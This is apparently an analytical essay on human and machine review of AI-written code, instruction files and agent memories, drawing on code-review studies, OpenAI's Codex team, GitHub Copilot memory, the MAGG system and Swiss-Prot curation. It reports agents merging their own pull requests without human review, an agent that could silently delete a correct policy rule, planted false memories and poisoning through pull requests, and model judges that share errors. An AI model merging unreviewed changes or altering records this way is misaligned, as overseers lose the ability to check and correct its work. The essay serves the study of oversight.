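*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how code review changed at a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year by adopting AI. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. None of them worked for the company.

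Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. More developers were active too, so the total number of pull requests was 3.1 times as high. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
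|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Because total volume tripled, these shares imply that the number of pull requests no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The number with a written human comment rose by only about two thirds, not much faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

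Each reviewer seems to have had a fixed capacity for careful reading, and the rest of the new work was approved with a click or merged without human review. Some reviewers who approve without comment have read everything and found nothing wrong. But the median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so it seems unlikely that people read twice as many with the same care.

Reviews also took longer. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size, He and colleagues found that those attributed to AI took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge. They also drew about 9% more human comments, but no more rounds of revision. So when people did review AI-written code, they weren't simply approving it without scrutiny.

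Delays continued for pull requests that received written comments from a person. The slowest tenth of these took at least 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase. Across all the company's pull requests, the same measure peaked at 66 hours in 2025 and was lower in early 2026, because more pull requests skipped this kind of review. Late in the study, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

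He and colleagues call their productivity estimates an upper bound rather than an industry average, because conditions at this company were unusually good for AI. Engineers had no spending limit on AI tools, many repositories were new, and management pushed hard for adoption. After adopting AI, developers opened about 44% more pull requests in repositories created since 2022, but only about 12% more in older ones, and that smaller gain could be due to chance. The 2.09 figure also includes changes that affected everyone at the company. Their main estimate of the gain linked to a developer's own AI use is 1.46.

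The upper bound on output doesn't limit the strain on reviewers. A company with a smaller increase in output could have just as much trouble if it has fewer people who know the code.

### Why few reverts prove little

The share of pull requests that revert (undo) an earlier one fell slightly over the study, and the merge rate was roughly stable, drifting from 91% to 85%. Developers were slightly more likely to open a bug fix in the week after merging an AI-written change, but they were also more likely to open a new feature, so they may just have been busier. He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they claim no more than that because the measures miss many defects, outages and later maintenance problems.

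The figures also can't show whether reviewers understood what they approved. A revert happens only if someone notices a problem, traces it to a particular pull request and undoes the pull request instead of patching the problem. The false line about the quick tests would probably never cause a revert, because even someone who noticed it would delete only that line and keep the fix for the dates.

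The share of pull requests with human comments nearly halved, and reverts didn't go up. Automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, the code may have been better, or human comments may never have prevented many reverts. In each case, the revert rate could stay flat even if reviewers understood much less than before.

The study doesn't report results for instruction files either. It groups documentation with tests and dependency updates as maintenance, so a rise in false documentation would barely show in its results.

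Review is thin outside this company too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. About 80% of pull requests without traces of AI had a formal review by someone other than the author. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

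In another open-source sample, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without explicit review. Those from developers with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. Changes to instruction files should instead get more scrutiny when they come from newcomers, who are less likely to know whether an agent's tip is true.

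### A product with no human-written code

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that made human review optional. Starting in late August 2025, the team had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, write an entire software product, including the tests and documentation. After five months, the repository had about a million lines of code and 1,500 merged pull requests. Lopopolo reports a rate of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day for a team of three, which has since grown to seven. If three engineers handled all the pull requests, each was responsible for about 100 a month, more than twice the rate at the company that He and colleagues studied.

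Reading all of this would have taken each engineer most of the working day. A million lines over 1,500 pull requests is about 670 lines each, so 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day come to more than 2,300 lines. At an assumed 400 lines an hour, reading them would take almost six hours.

Codex therefore reviews its own changes, asks other agents to review them, and revises until all the agent reviewers approve. It often merges the pull request itself. Engineers may review the changes but don't have to. They decide what to build, turn users' feedback into criteria the work has to meet, and check the results, so they mostly judge the product rather than the text behind it.

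The team first tried putting everything agents needed to know into one big AGENTS.md. The file took up space that agents needed for the task, its rules went stale, and agents couldn't tell which ones still applied. AGENTS.md is now about 100 lines long and serves as a table of contents for the docs folder, which is the team's authoritative record. The folder includes product specifications, design documents marked as verified or unverified, and plans with decision logs. Engineers also have to add decisions from chat threads to the repository, because agents can't see them otherwise.

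A short index is a sensible design for review because a person can read 100 lines in a few minutes. A false line in the index still reaches every session, whereas a mistake in a longer document reaches only the agents that open it.

Automated checks test whether the documents are up to date, properly structured and linked to each other. A "doc-gardening" agent regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code and opens pull requests to fix them. This can catch documents that become outdated after they are approved.

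But comparing a document with the code only helps if the code is right. Suppose a document requires a manager's approval for refunds over $500, and an agent accidentally removes that check from the program. The doc-gardening agent finds the mismatch and might resolve it by deleting the rule from the document. The code and the document then agree, so nothing in them shows the next agent that the company's policy is different. A person who knew the policy could catch the mistake in the pull request, but nobody is required to read it.

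If a written rule isn't enough, the team turns it into a program that checks every change. Many of these rules start as review comments or user-reported bugs. This uses people's time well, because someone can make a judgement once and have it applied to hundreds of later changes. A bad rule also applies to every change, but engineers are likely to notice when a check keeps blocking good code, and less likely to notice when agents follow a bad sentence in a document.

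The team used to spend every Friday cleaning up what it calls "AI slop". Agents now do this on a regular schedule, and most of their clean-up pull requests take less than a minute to review. That is probably enough time for a simple code change, but it isn't enough to check a claim about how the system behaves. The testers of Claude Code's permission prompts also did badly when they gave quick approvals in a row.

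Lopopolo's article is good evidence that a team can work this way and ship a product that hundreds of colleagues use. It is weak evidence about quality because it gives no defect rate, outage count or comparison with another team. It also doesn't report how many documents were wrong or how often the doc-gardening agent repaired them correctly. The team estimates that the work took about a tenth of the usual time, but it is part of OpenAI, which sells Codex. Lopopolo acknowledges that nobody knows how a codebase like this will hold up over several years, and warns against assuming that the approach works elsewhere without similar investment.

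The argument for letting changes through quickly is that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". This makes sense for a broken button, which users will report. A false note may be easy to correct, but someone has to find the mistake first.

### Who writes the better guidance

Skipping human review would matter less if agents wrote reliable instructions. Gloaguen and colleagues at ETH Zurich and LogicStar.ai tested this on 138 real programming tasks from 12 repositories whose developers had already added an instruction file. Each agent tried every task with no file, with a file newly generated by a model, and with the developers' file. A task counted as solved if the agent's code passed all the tests.

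Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *SkillsBench* for skills, the instruction files that Devin also uses for repeatable tasks. Their 87 tasks include analysing flood risk and scheduling factory work. They had an agent write a skill for a type of task without solving it, then gave the skill to the same kind of agent in a fresh session. They compared the results with those for curated skills, which people had reviewed for errors.

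| Experiment | Agent | No guidance | Model-written, unreviewed | Committed or reviewed by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| | Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| | Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| | Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Li and colleagues | Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
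| | Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| | Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

On average in the first experiment, the developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points and the model-written files lowered it by about 2. Either change could be due to chance, but the gap between the two kinds of file was statistically significant (p = 0.038). On another 300 tasks from popular repositories, which had no developers' files for comparison, model-written files made almost no difference to the success rate.

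The context files raised costs by 20% on one set of tasks and 23% on the other, apparently because they encouraged agents to do more testing and exploring. An earlier study mentioned in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) instead reported savings in time and text processed, but it didn't control for how the files reached the agent.

Gloaguen and colleagues also deleted all other documentation from the repositories and reran three of the agents. The model-written files then improved performance by 2.7% and beat the developers' files. So the summaries were useful but mostly repeated what agents could already read in the other documentation. Developers presumably add more when they write down what isn't in the repository, like the domain owner in Snowflake's demonstration, who knew what INTERNAL meant.

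The gap in *SkillsBench* is much larger, partly because contributors had to submit tasks that were much easier with a skill, so the curated skills were bound to help. This doesn't explain why agents did worse with model-written skills than with no skills. Bad advice can't be the whole explanation, because in 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs that the researchers examined closely, the agent never opened the generated skills. In at least one Claude Code task, the agent used up the run writing the skill and never produced an answer. In an earlier version of the benchmark, agents wrote advice for themselves before starting, and their scores fell by an average of only 1.3 points.

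Bad advice did cause failures when agents used it. In one task, an agent had to calculate the mass of a scanned object. The generated skill stated as fact that the measurements were in millimetres and included a script to convert them. In both runs, the agent used the script without checking the units, and the mass was wrong by a factor of about 1,000. The curated skill warned against this assumption. The benchmark's maintainers later accepted answers based on millimetres too, so the task may have been ambiguous.

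The generated skill that most clearly succeeded listed the exact parts of one program that needed fixing. A reviewer should reject it because it gave away the answer to that task and was no use for any other.

Human review doesn't guarantee good guidance either. Curated skills made results worse on 13 of the 87 tasks, for example by leading the agent to use a needlessly complicated method. The longest skills raised the success rate by only 0.7 points, compared with about 20 for short and medium ones, although only five tasks had skills that long. Gloaguen and colleagues found no link between the length of an instruction file and success, so the evidence for keeping guidance short, as OpenAI does with its index, is mixed.

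Agents also have to find the right document. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that agents perform substantially worse when they must choose which curated skills to load, and when irrelevant skills are mixed in with the relevant ones. A team could therefore approve only accurate documents and still benefit less from them as the collection grows.

Model-written guidance can also improve without human editing. In *Skill∞* (2026), an automatic method for optimising skills scored 60.7% on *SkillsBench*, compared with 56.4% for curated skills, 42.9% for ordinary model-written skills and 45.5% for no skills. The method's developers ran this test themselves. Such methods also depend on tasks that software can score, and an agent cannot learn the company's refund policy from a score.

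### Drafts that a person has approved

These experiments don't cleanly compare human authors with models. Li and colleagues required people to write the task descriptions but only to review the skills, so models may have drafted some of the curated skills. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude from the files' length and an AI detector that the developers' files were probably "human-written or edited", but some could also have started as model drafts that a developer approved.

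In both experiments, however, the agents received the model-written text without any human review, so its poor results don't show that an approved draft would do badly. A reviewer who knew the right units could have corrected the skill for the scanned object in seconds.

If a reviewer approves a draft unchanged, agents get the same text they would have gotten without a review, so a reviewer who doesn't edit can help only by rejecting drafts. Silent approval was the most common kind of human review at the company that He and colleagues studied.

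Shortening a draft may save money but probably doesn't make agents more successful. Gloaguen and colleagues had a model remove whole sections from the generated files. Removing the section on testing cut costs by about 21% on one set of tasks and 16% on the other, and didn't significantly change success rates. A reviewer who wants to raise success rates would probably have to correct errors or add facts that the agent couldn't have found.

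A direct test of whether review helps agents succeed would have developers approve, edit or reject model-written files for repositories they know. Agents would then attempt the same tasks with the original drafts and with the reviewed versions.

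## GitHub Copilot and MAGG, where no person approves each entry

Some systems add agents' entries to a shared store without a person approving each one, and rely on models to catch errors. Before GitHub Copilot's agents use a stored fact, they compare it with the code. In MAGG, a research system from the University of Maryland, models screen facts before they enter the store.

### Checking a fact at the time of use

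Copilot is GitHub's family of coding agents. One writes code, another reviews pull requests, and a third works in the command line. GitHub's *Copilot memory early access for Pro and Pro+* (2025) announced a memory shared by the code-writing and review agents in December 2025, and a post on the company's engineering blog explained the design in January 2026.

GitHub considered a background service that would remove duplicates, settle conflicts and delete old entries, much like Anthropic's dreams. It decided that this would be complicated and expensive at its scale, and that agents would still have to reconcile the result with the code they were working on. Instead, an agent that learns something useful saves it with citations to the lines of code that support it. A later agent reads those lines before relying on the fact. This is much easier than rediscovering the fact, and it caused no significant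 delay in GitHub's tests.

In one of GitHub's examples, Copilot reviews a pull request and notices that the program's log files, which record what the program does, follow the pattern "app-YYYYMMDD.log". It also notices that the program uses a tool called Winston to log the time, an error code and the user's ID. Copilot stores this as a fact about the repository, with pointers to the relevant code.

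Later, someone asks the coding agent to build a microservice, a small program that works alongside others. GitHub's software puts the repository's most recent memories into the agent's prompt, including the one about logs. The agent opens the cited lines, confirms that they still match the memory, and sets up the new logs the same way. It may also store the fact again to renew its date. When a developer asks the command-line agent about a fault on 15 January, that agent can identify app-20260115.log as the file to open.

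If the team had switched to hourly log files before anyone asked for the microservice, the cited lines would show the new pattern. GitHub's prompt encourages the agent to save a corrected memory in that case, and also when a citation points to code that no longer exists.

The switch to hourly files may also exist on only one branch. The same note is then true for an agent on one branch and false for an agent on another on the same day, so no single approval could be right for both.

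Without a check of this kind, agents easily retrieve outdated values. *Temporal Validity on Real Software Histories* (2026) tested memory systems on changes from real GitHub fixes. According to *PROJECTMEM* (2026), ordinary retrieval gave the outdated value in 36 to 38% of cases when the system had to answer. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) therefore recommends treating every retrieved memory as a hypothesis until the agent has checked it.

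### What GitHub measured

GitHub first planted false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. It reports that agents consistently checked the citations, noticed the contradictions and corrected the memories, but it doesn't report how many memories it planted. These memories were also easy to catch, because checking the cited lines was enough to show that something was wrong. It would be harder to catch a wrong conclusion drawn from real code, for instance that one program's log format is a rule for the whole team.

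In a second test, agents filled the memory by working on older tasks. GitHub deliberately included many memories from abandoned branches, then had Copilot review later pull requests. Memory raised precision by 3% and recall by 4%. In code review, precision usually means the share of the agent's comments that are right, and recall means the share of real problems it finds.

GitHub also compared results for real developers using Copilot with and without memory. They merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests with memory and 83% without it. Positive feedback on review comments was 77% with memory and 75% without it. GitHub gives a p-value below 0.00001 for both differences. A two-point difference needs many thousands of ratings to reach that level.

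Both gains are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but like Harvey's completion rate, neither figure measures how many memories were true. GitHub, which sells Copilot, also doesn't report results for memory without the citation check, so readers can't tell how much the check contributed.

GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) promises that "stale or inaccurate context is never used". This goes further than the engineering post, which describes prompting the agent to check each memory. The agent could still use a stale or inaccurate memory if it ignored that instruction or misread the code.

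### Who can create and delete memories

Copilot stores facts about a repository only when someone with write access started the task. It uses those facts only in that repository, for people who can read it. Someone without write access therefore can't add a memory to a public project by running their own Copilot on it.

However, the rule limits who can start the task without limiting where the information comes from. If a maintainer asks Copilot to review a stranger's pull request, Copilot could presumably learn a false convention from it. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot can save facts from unmerged pull requests. GitHub relies on the later check against the current code to keep those facts from affecting anyone's work.

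Copilot deletes any memory that goes unused for 28 days. Successful validation and use can reset the timer, so a memory that is used often may last indefinitely. Repository owners can read the list of facts and delete any of them for everyone. Asking an agent to forget a fact only "downvotes" the memory, according to the documentation for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, and someone has to delete it in the settings to remove it permanently.

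Copilot's command-line agent is a partial exception, because it asks for permission before it saves a memory. GitHub announced in *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (May 2026) that this prompt would show whether the entry is a private preference or a fact for all contributors. The same update let administrators switch memory off for a repository, which stops Copilot from reading the existing facts but doesn't delete them.

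GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* adds that users can answer the prompt with "don't ask again in this repo". Many probably will, given how people respond to Claude Code's requests. Once one developer chooses this option, unread facts can reach all their colleagues.

### What the code can't confirm

Another of GitHub's examples shows the limits of checking against code. Copilot sees a developer change the version number to v2.1.4 in three files at once, and stores a rule that the three numbers must match. A later agent can open the files and confirm that the numbers match, but it can't tell from this whether they have to. The team might number its documentation separately, and the versions might have coincided this once. The rule is probably right, but it comes from Copilot's interpretation of the code.

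A mistaken rule can even lead agents to create evidence for it. If Copilot mistakes one program's log format for the team's standard, the coding agent will copy it into the new microservice. The next agent that looks for evidence of the rule will then find two programs that follow it instead of one.

Some claims about code also can't be checked just by reading it. In the AGENTS.md example, reading the repository would not show that the tip about the test suite is false.

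Since May 2026, Copilot has also stored users' personal preferences, such as the tone or style for describing changes (GitHub, *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Pro, Pro+ users*, 2026). GitHub handles these differently, with citations that may include quotes from the user, and Copilot uses its "best judgment" to decide whether a preference still applies. A quote can show that the user once asked for short summaries, but not that they want them in every project. A wrong preference affects only that user, who can delete it.

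The reasons for past decisions are harder to check and affect more people. Suppose a contract requires a company to use a certain payment service, but an agent records that the company chose it for its low price. The cited code calls that service, so the memory passes the check. When the price rises, a later agent may recommend a switch that would breach the contract.

In *Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle*, Guo (2026) points out that the alternatives and constraints behind a change often exist only in the agent's conversation, which disappears after the session. He proposes recording them with the code, where they go through the same review. A person who took part in the decision could then correct the recorded reason for the change.

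Even when a fact can be checked against code, a pointer to the location may not be enough to keep it reliable. Hsu, Chi and Everett (2026), in *EA-Graph*, observe that ordinary notes record where an agent checked a claim, but not what it found there. If one entry in a price table changes, the project still builds and the pointer still works. Their system therefore stores a digest, a short value computed from the content, with each claim. If the digest changes, the claim needs to be checked again. If the new content isn't available, the system marks the claim as "unprovable" so that the agent doesn't have to guess.

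They tested this on seven artificial repositories, each with 96 program behaviours. Flagging every claim that depended on a changed file would have cast doubt on about 88 behaviours per repository, although only about 17 were affected. In all seven repositories, the small Haiku model judged old claims better with the detailed records than with prose notes or no notes. The larger Sonnet model made no mistakes with the records, but it often made none without them either, so that comparison was inconclusive.

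### MAGG's domain experts

*From Extraction to Governed Memory* (Bykampadi, Mokaria and colleagues, 2026) describes MAGG, a system that checks facts before storing them, whereas Copilot stores them first and checks them later. MAGG reads documents and builds a knowledge graph, in which each fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object. For example, a fact might record that a certain decoding method is "used for" machine translation.

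Several agents prepare each candidate. They find the people, methods or other things that a document mentions, propose relations between them, attach the supporting passages and filter out unsupported claims. Each agent gives a confidence score from 0 to 1. Facts that score at least 0.7 proceed, and those below 0.35 are discarded. Three agents vote on the rest and debate if the vote is close. In one example, an agent wrote "Minimum Bayes-Risk" where the document had "Minimum Bayes-Risk decoding". The fact scored 0.62, which made it worth repairing.

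The remaining candidates go to "domain experts", which are models, not people. Each expert is responsible for one subject area, and several can be responsible for a fact that touches more than one area. The expert receives the source passage, related facts already in the graph and past decisions on similar candidates. It can approve the fact, reject it, revise it or escalate it, and MAGG logs the decision with a reason.

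An escalated fact stays out of the graph until a later approval. Bykampadi and colleagues don't specify that a person has to give that approval, and they don't report how many facts the models escalated. A company that wants a person to review escalated facts would have to add that rule itself.

### Four routes into the graph

The researchers tested MAGG on 100 documents from SciERC, a collection of scientific texts with a reference list of facts. They compared four ways of adding facts to the graph, all using GPT-5. Direct insertion adds the facts after basic clean-up. Source-grounded insertion first attaches passages and filters out unsupported claims. The third method adds one model that reviews all the candidates, and the fourth is MAGG with its domain experts.

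Here precision P is the share of admitted facts that match the reference list, and recall R is the share of the list that ends up in the graph. A system can get high precision by admitting only a few safe facts, or high recall by admitting everything. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

MAGG has a precision of 0.129 and a recall of 0.199, for an F1 score of 0.156. The strict scores below count only exact matches, while the last column allows for differences in wording.

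| Route | Facts admitted | Strict precision | Strict recall | Strict F1 | F1 allowing for wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct insertion | 2,881 | 0.066 | 0.271 | 0.106 | 0.192 |
| Source-grounded insertion | 2,912 | 0.067 | 0.277 | 0.107 | 0.198 |
| One reviewing model | 1,599 | 0.103 | 0.234 | 0.143 | 0.271 |
| MAGG | 1,077 | 0.129 | 0.199 | 0.156 | 0.290 |

By these shares, about 190 of the directly inserted facts matched the list, compared with about 139 of MAGG's. MAGG's graph has about 50 fewer matching facts, but also about 1,750 fewer that don't match. This is an improvement if most of those 1,750 are wrong, but the list is incomplete, so a fact that isn't on it may be true.

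Without domain experts, the single reviewing model achieved about three quarters of MAGG's gain in strict F1 over direct insertion. It used about 123 tokens (the units of text that models process) to review each candidate, compared with 1,309 for the domain experts. A company with a limited budget could reasonably start with one reviewing model.

Bykampadi and colleagues also had systems answer 100 questions that each required two facts. MAGG answered 51 exactly, compared with 38 for a graph built without review and 42 for Microsoft's GraphRAG. The researchers credit governance for the lead over the unreviewed graph. But MAGG also sends each question to the relevant subject areas, which the unreviewed graph doesn't have, so routing may explain part of the lead.

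### People check a sample

Because the reference list is incomplete, the researchers also had people check 120 facts against their source texts. Two annotators judged each fact without knowing which system had admitted it, and a third person settled disagreements. The paper doesn't describe their backgrounds. Before the third person stepped in, the two agreed on whether the source supported the fact in 85% of cases, on whether the relation was right in 75%, on the subject and object in 83%, and on usefulness in 88%.

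| Group | Facts | At least partly supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in MAGG's graph | 40 | 34 | 5 |
| Only in the unreviewed graph | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| In both | 20 | 17 | 3 |
| Revised by MAGG | 20 | 20 | 0 |

One fact in the first group had unclear support. By a rough calculation, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 34 and 25 about 4% of the time. All 20 revised facts were supported, which is encouraging because many approval systems offer only yes or no. With so few facts, though, the true share of unsupported revised facts could plausibly be as high as about 14%.

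Machine review still left errors in the graph. Of the 60 sampled facts that MAGG had admitted without revision, eight had no support in the source. MAGG also missed some good facts. Of the 40 facts that appeared only in the unreviewed graph, 25 had at least partial support. MAGG's experts may have rejected these facts, or its other agents may never have proposed them.

The researchers took a fixed number of facts from each group, so the sample doesn't give an error rate for the whole graph. A company can estimate that rate for its own store by checking entries drawn at random. If people check 200 entries and find 20 bad ones, the true share of bad entries is probably between 6% and 14%, whether the store holds 2,000 entries or 200,000. At four minutes per entry, checking 200 takes about 13 hours, and the sample doesn't need to grow as agents write more.

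Reviewing a sample catches only a small part of the bad entries in a large store, so its main use is to show when the automatic checks have stopped working. It also depends on careful reviewers, because if they recognise only half of the bad entries they see, the true share of bad entries is about twice what they report.

### Which objections the results answer

Volume is the most obvious reason to use machine reviewers. A person spending four minutes on each fact would need about 194 hours to review the 2,912 that source-grounded insertion extracted from 100 documents. OpenAI's team, which made human review of pull requests optional, faced the same problem. Copilot's agents have less to check because they check only the facts they are about to use.

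Copilot's design also keeps facts up to date, as long as they can be checked against the code. MAGG's review is less useful for this because it compares a fact with the document it came from, which may itself be out of date.

Supporters can also argue that models are more consistent than people. The two reviewers in the GovMem experiment often disagreed, while a model applies the same instructions to every candidate. But the same model can judge the same candidate differently on a second try, and neither GitHub nor the Maryland group reports testing for this.

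A more serious objection is that the reviewing model may share the writing model's mistakes. In the MAGG tests, GPT-5 did both the writing and the reviewing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models acting as judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer.

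Adding more reviewers may not help much. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. MAGG's three voters are the same model in different roles, so they are probably no more independent than those nine.

Showing the reviewer the source helps. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge missed an error when it saw only the answer, but flagged it when it also saw the three source passages. Copilot's agents and MAGG's experts have access to the source, but they can still misread it in the same way as the agent that wrote the fact.

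MAGG's second route admitted slightly more facts than direct insertion and scored almost the same, even though the model that filtered the facts had access to the source. That model had instructions to accept reasonable inferences and reject only claims that the text clearly contradicted or didn't support at all. These lenient instructions may explain why it rejected so few facts.

The human check of MAGG's facts therefore answers part of the objection, by showing that a model can improve a store even when it reviews its own kind of output. But nobody knows how many of the eight unsupported facts got through because GPT-5 made the same mistake when producing and reviewing them. The researchers could find out by having another company's model review the same candidates and people judge the results. They acknowledge that they haven't tested other models.

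None of the results address accountability. MAGG's log can show which model approved a false fact and why, but no person has vouched for the fact. A repository owner can delete Copilot's facts but has no duty to read them, and may never have opened the list.

VS Code's documentation recommends keeping reviewed team requirements in the project's own documents. For notes stored on a developer's computer, it suggests waiting until a note has proved stable and useful, checking it against the code, and then moving it into a shared document through the team's normal review. Teams could do the same with Copilot's shared memory. People would then have to approve only the few notes that last, and could start with the reasons and rules that agents can't verify by reading code.

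## Swiss-Prot, a protein database curated by hand

Biologists were deciding which machine-produced entries to trust long before AI agents wrote notes. UniProt, a free protein database run by institutes in Switzerland, Britain and the United States, has two parts. Swiss-Prot, which first appeared in 1986, holds entries that expert curators have reviewed. TrEMBL was added later, as sequencing sped up, and holds entries that only software has annotated. For decades, UniProt has had far more candidate entries than people can read, and notes written by AI agents present the same problem. UniProt's software works very differently from these agents, though. It mostly applies rules and statistical models, while an agent explores a task and writes down what it learned.

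### One entry in 350

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists can work out its sequence from an organism's DNA. Finding out what the protein does takes experiments, which nobody has done for most proteins. A typical entry therefore starts as a sequence with a predicted name and function, called its annotation.

In 2015, *Shared resources, shared costs* reported that the whole database had over 90 million entries. By 2024 it had about 246 million, according to *UniProt* (Bateman, Martin and colleagues, 2024), an overview by the team that runs the database. In January 2026, DDBJ (2026), Japan's DNA database, listed 574,627 reviewed entries and 202,556,314 unreviewed ones, so about one entry in 350 (0.28%) was reviewed.

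The total fell after 2024 because UniProt began removing unreviewed entries. UniProt's *Capturing the Diversity of Life* (2025) explains that laboratories keep sequencing the same species, which fills the database with near-copies. UniProt now keeps mainly the proteins from one or a few representative genomes per species. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder counted about 141 million entries that would stay, including all of Swiss-Prot (*UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome*, 2026). Reviewed entries would then make up about 0.4% of the total.

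Curators contributed little to this increase. The database had 573,661 reviewed entries in October 2025 (UniProt, 2025) and 576,073 in November 2026 (UniProt, 2026), a net gain of 2,412. At that rate, curators would need about 58,000 years to review the remaining entries.

Curators spend much of their time on entries that are already in Swiss-Prot. Between the same two releases, the number of publications cited there rose by about 8,000, more than three for every entry gained. UniProt revised the annotations of 506,048 reviewed entries, 88% of the total, between its last two releases of 2026. People can't have reread half a million entries in that time, so software must have made most of these changes in bulk. A curator therefore hasn't necessarily looked at the latest version of a Swiss-Prot entry.

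### What a curator does

*The art of biocuration*, written by Baillie Gerritsen and Blatter for Swiss-Prot's 30th anniversary, described a team of about 70 curators, most of them with doctorates and a background in laboratory work. A curator usually starts with one protein or a group of related proteins and searches for papers. Curators can often rule out a paper from its abstract. They read the remaining papers, check the protein's sequence in detail, and look at what the database already holds on related proteins. If papers conflict, the curator decides what the evidence supports. The curator then writes a summary in ordinary language and adds standard terms that software can read.

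When curators add information, they link each piece to its source. Many databases also use evidence codes, short labels for the kind of support a claim has. For instance, "Inferred from Direct Assay" means that someone tested the function in an experiment. *Exploring protein glycosylation across GlyGen, UniProtKB, and related knowledgebases for data integration* explains that a reader can trace each statement in UniProt to a publication, a rule or an algorithm. Anthropic's memory stores don't link sentences to their evidence in this way.

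The work on a protein called Notum shows how curators correct an error. For over 20 years, biologists thought that Notum blocks a signalling pathway in cells by cutting molecules called glypicans. A curator reviewed more than 100 articles and found that two were enough to describe the protein. These two showed that Notum does block the pathway, but by removing a fatty acid from the signalling proteins. The curators updated the protein's name and function in the entries for ten species. They kept the old explanation under the heading "CAUTION", so anyone who finds it in an older paper can learn that it has been corrected.

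Curators also defer claims. When a paper linked variants of the gene DENND1B to asthma, the curators thought the evidence was too weak and left the claim out. By the time they updated the entry in 2016, other groups had published supporting results, so they added the claim and cited both papers.

A reviewed entry may never have been tested in a laboratory. UniProt grades the evidence that each protein exists. In its November 2026 figures, 21.2% of Swiss-Prot entries have direct evidence of the protein, while 66.9% rest on similarity to other proteins. So for most entries the curator has approved an inference, which is reasonable as long as the reader can see its basis.

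### How one wrong label spreads

Software often annotates a new protein by finding the most similar sequence in a database and copying its label. This usually works because similar proteins tend to have a common ancestor and do similar things. But a small difference in sequence can change which chemical reaction an enzyme carries out. If the software copies the label in such a case, the new entry is wrong, and the software may later copy the error to other proteins.

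Suppose each copied label has a 3% chance of landing on a protein with a different function, and nobody corrects mistakes. After ten rounds of copying from copies, about 26% of labels would be wrong (1 − 0.97^10), even though each step looked fairly safe. The copies would also look like agreement, although they all came from one source.

In *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009) measured how common such mistakes were. They chose 37 enzyme families whose functions laboratories had studied in detail. They then collected 7,255 sequences labelled as members of these families from Swiss-Prot, TrEMBL and two other large databases, GenBank NR and KEGG.

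Each enzyme family belongs to a superfamily, a larger group of related proteins that share some of their chemistry but carry out different reactions. The researchers checked whether each sequence fitted the pattern of its superfamily, fitted the pattern of its family, had the amino acids needed for the reaction, and scored high enough on a statistical model of the family. They counted a sequence as mislabelled if it failed any of these tests.

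Swiss-Prot's average error rate was at or very near 0% in four of the six superfamilies. In the other three databases, superfamily averages were as high as 63%. In TrEMBL, 22% of the labels in the enolase superfamily and 32% in the crotonase superfamily were wrong. For ten of the 37 families, the error rate exceeded 80% in at least one database.

The test seems to have been reliable. Experiments published later on 27 more of the proteins matched its result in 26 cases. The researchers found published evidence against their judgement for only six of 1,155 sequences they had called mislabelled.

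One mislabelled sequence was named "mandelate racemase" but closely matched a different enzyme, fuconate dehydratase. Eleven other very similar sequences had the same wrong name, probably because software had copied it from one to the next. Among the GenBank NR sequences in these 37 families, almost none submitted in 1993 were mislabelled, compared with about 40% of those submitted in 2005. Better methods had become available between those years, but people kept simply copying labels.

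Most mistakes (85%) were labels more specific than the evidence allowed. For example, the evidence showed which superfamily a protein belonged to, but the label named a particular reaction. Schnoes and colleagues recommend labelling a protein only as precisely as the evidence permits. Following the same advice would have prevented the overly broad note about a user's preference for Python.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference was due to review. Curators choose proteins that scientists have studied, and these are easier to label correctly. A fair test would compare the same proteins' labels before and after curation. Swiss-Prot also did not have the lowest error rate in the terpene cyclase superfamily, where its rate was 4%, against 3% in KEGG and 8% in TrEMBL. A few of its families had quite high error rates.

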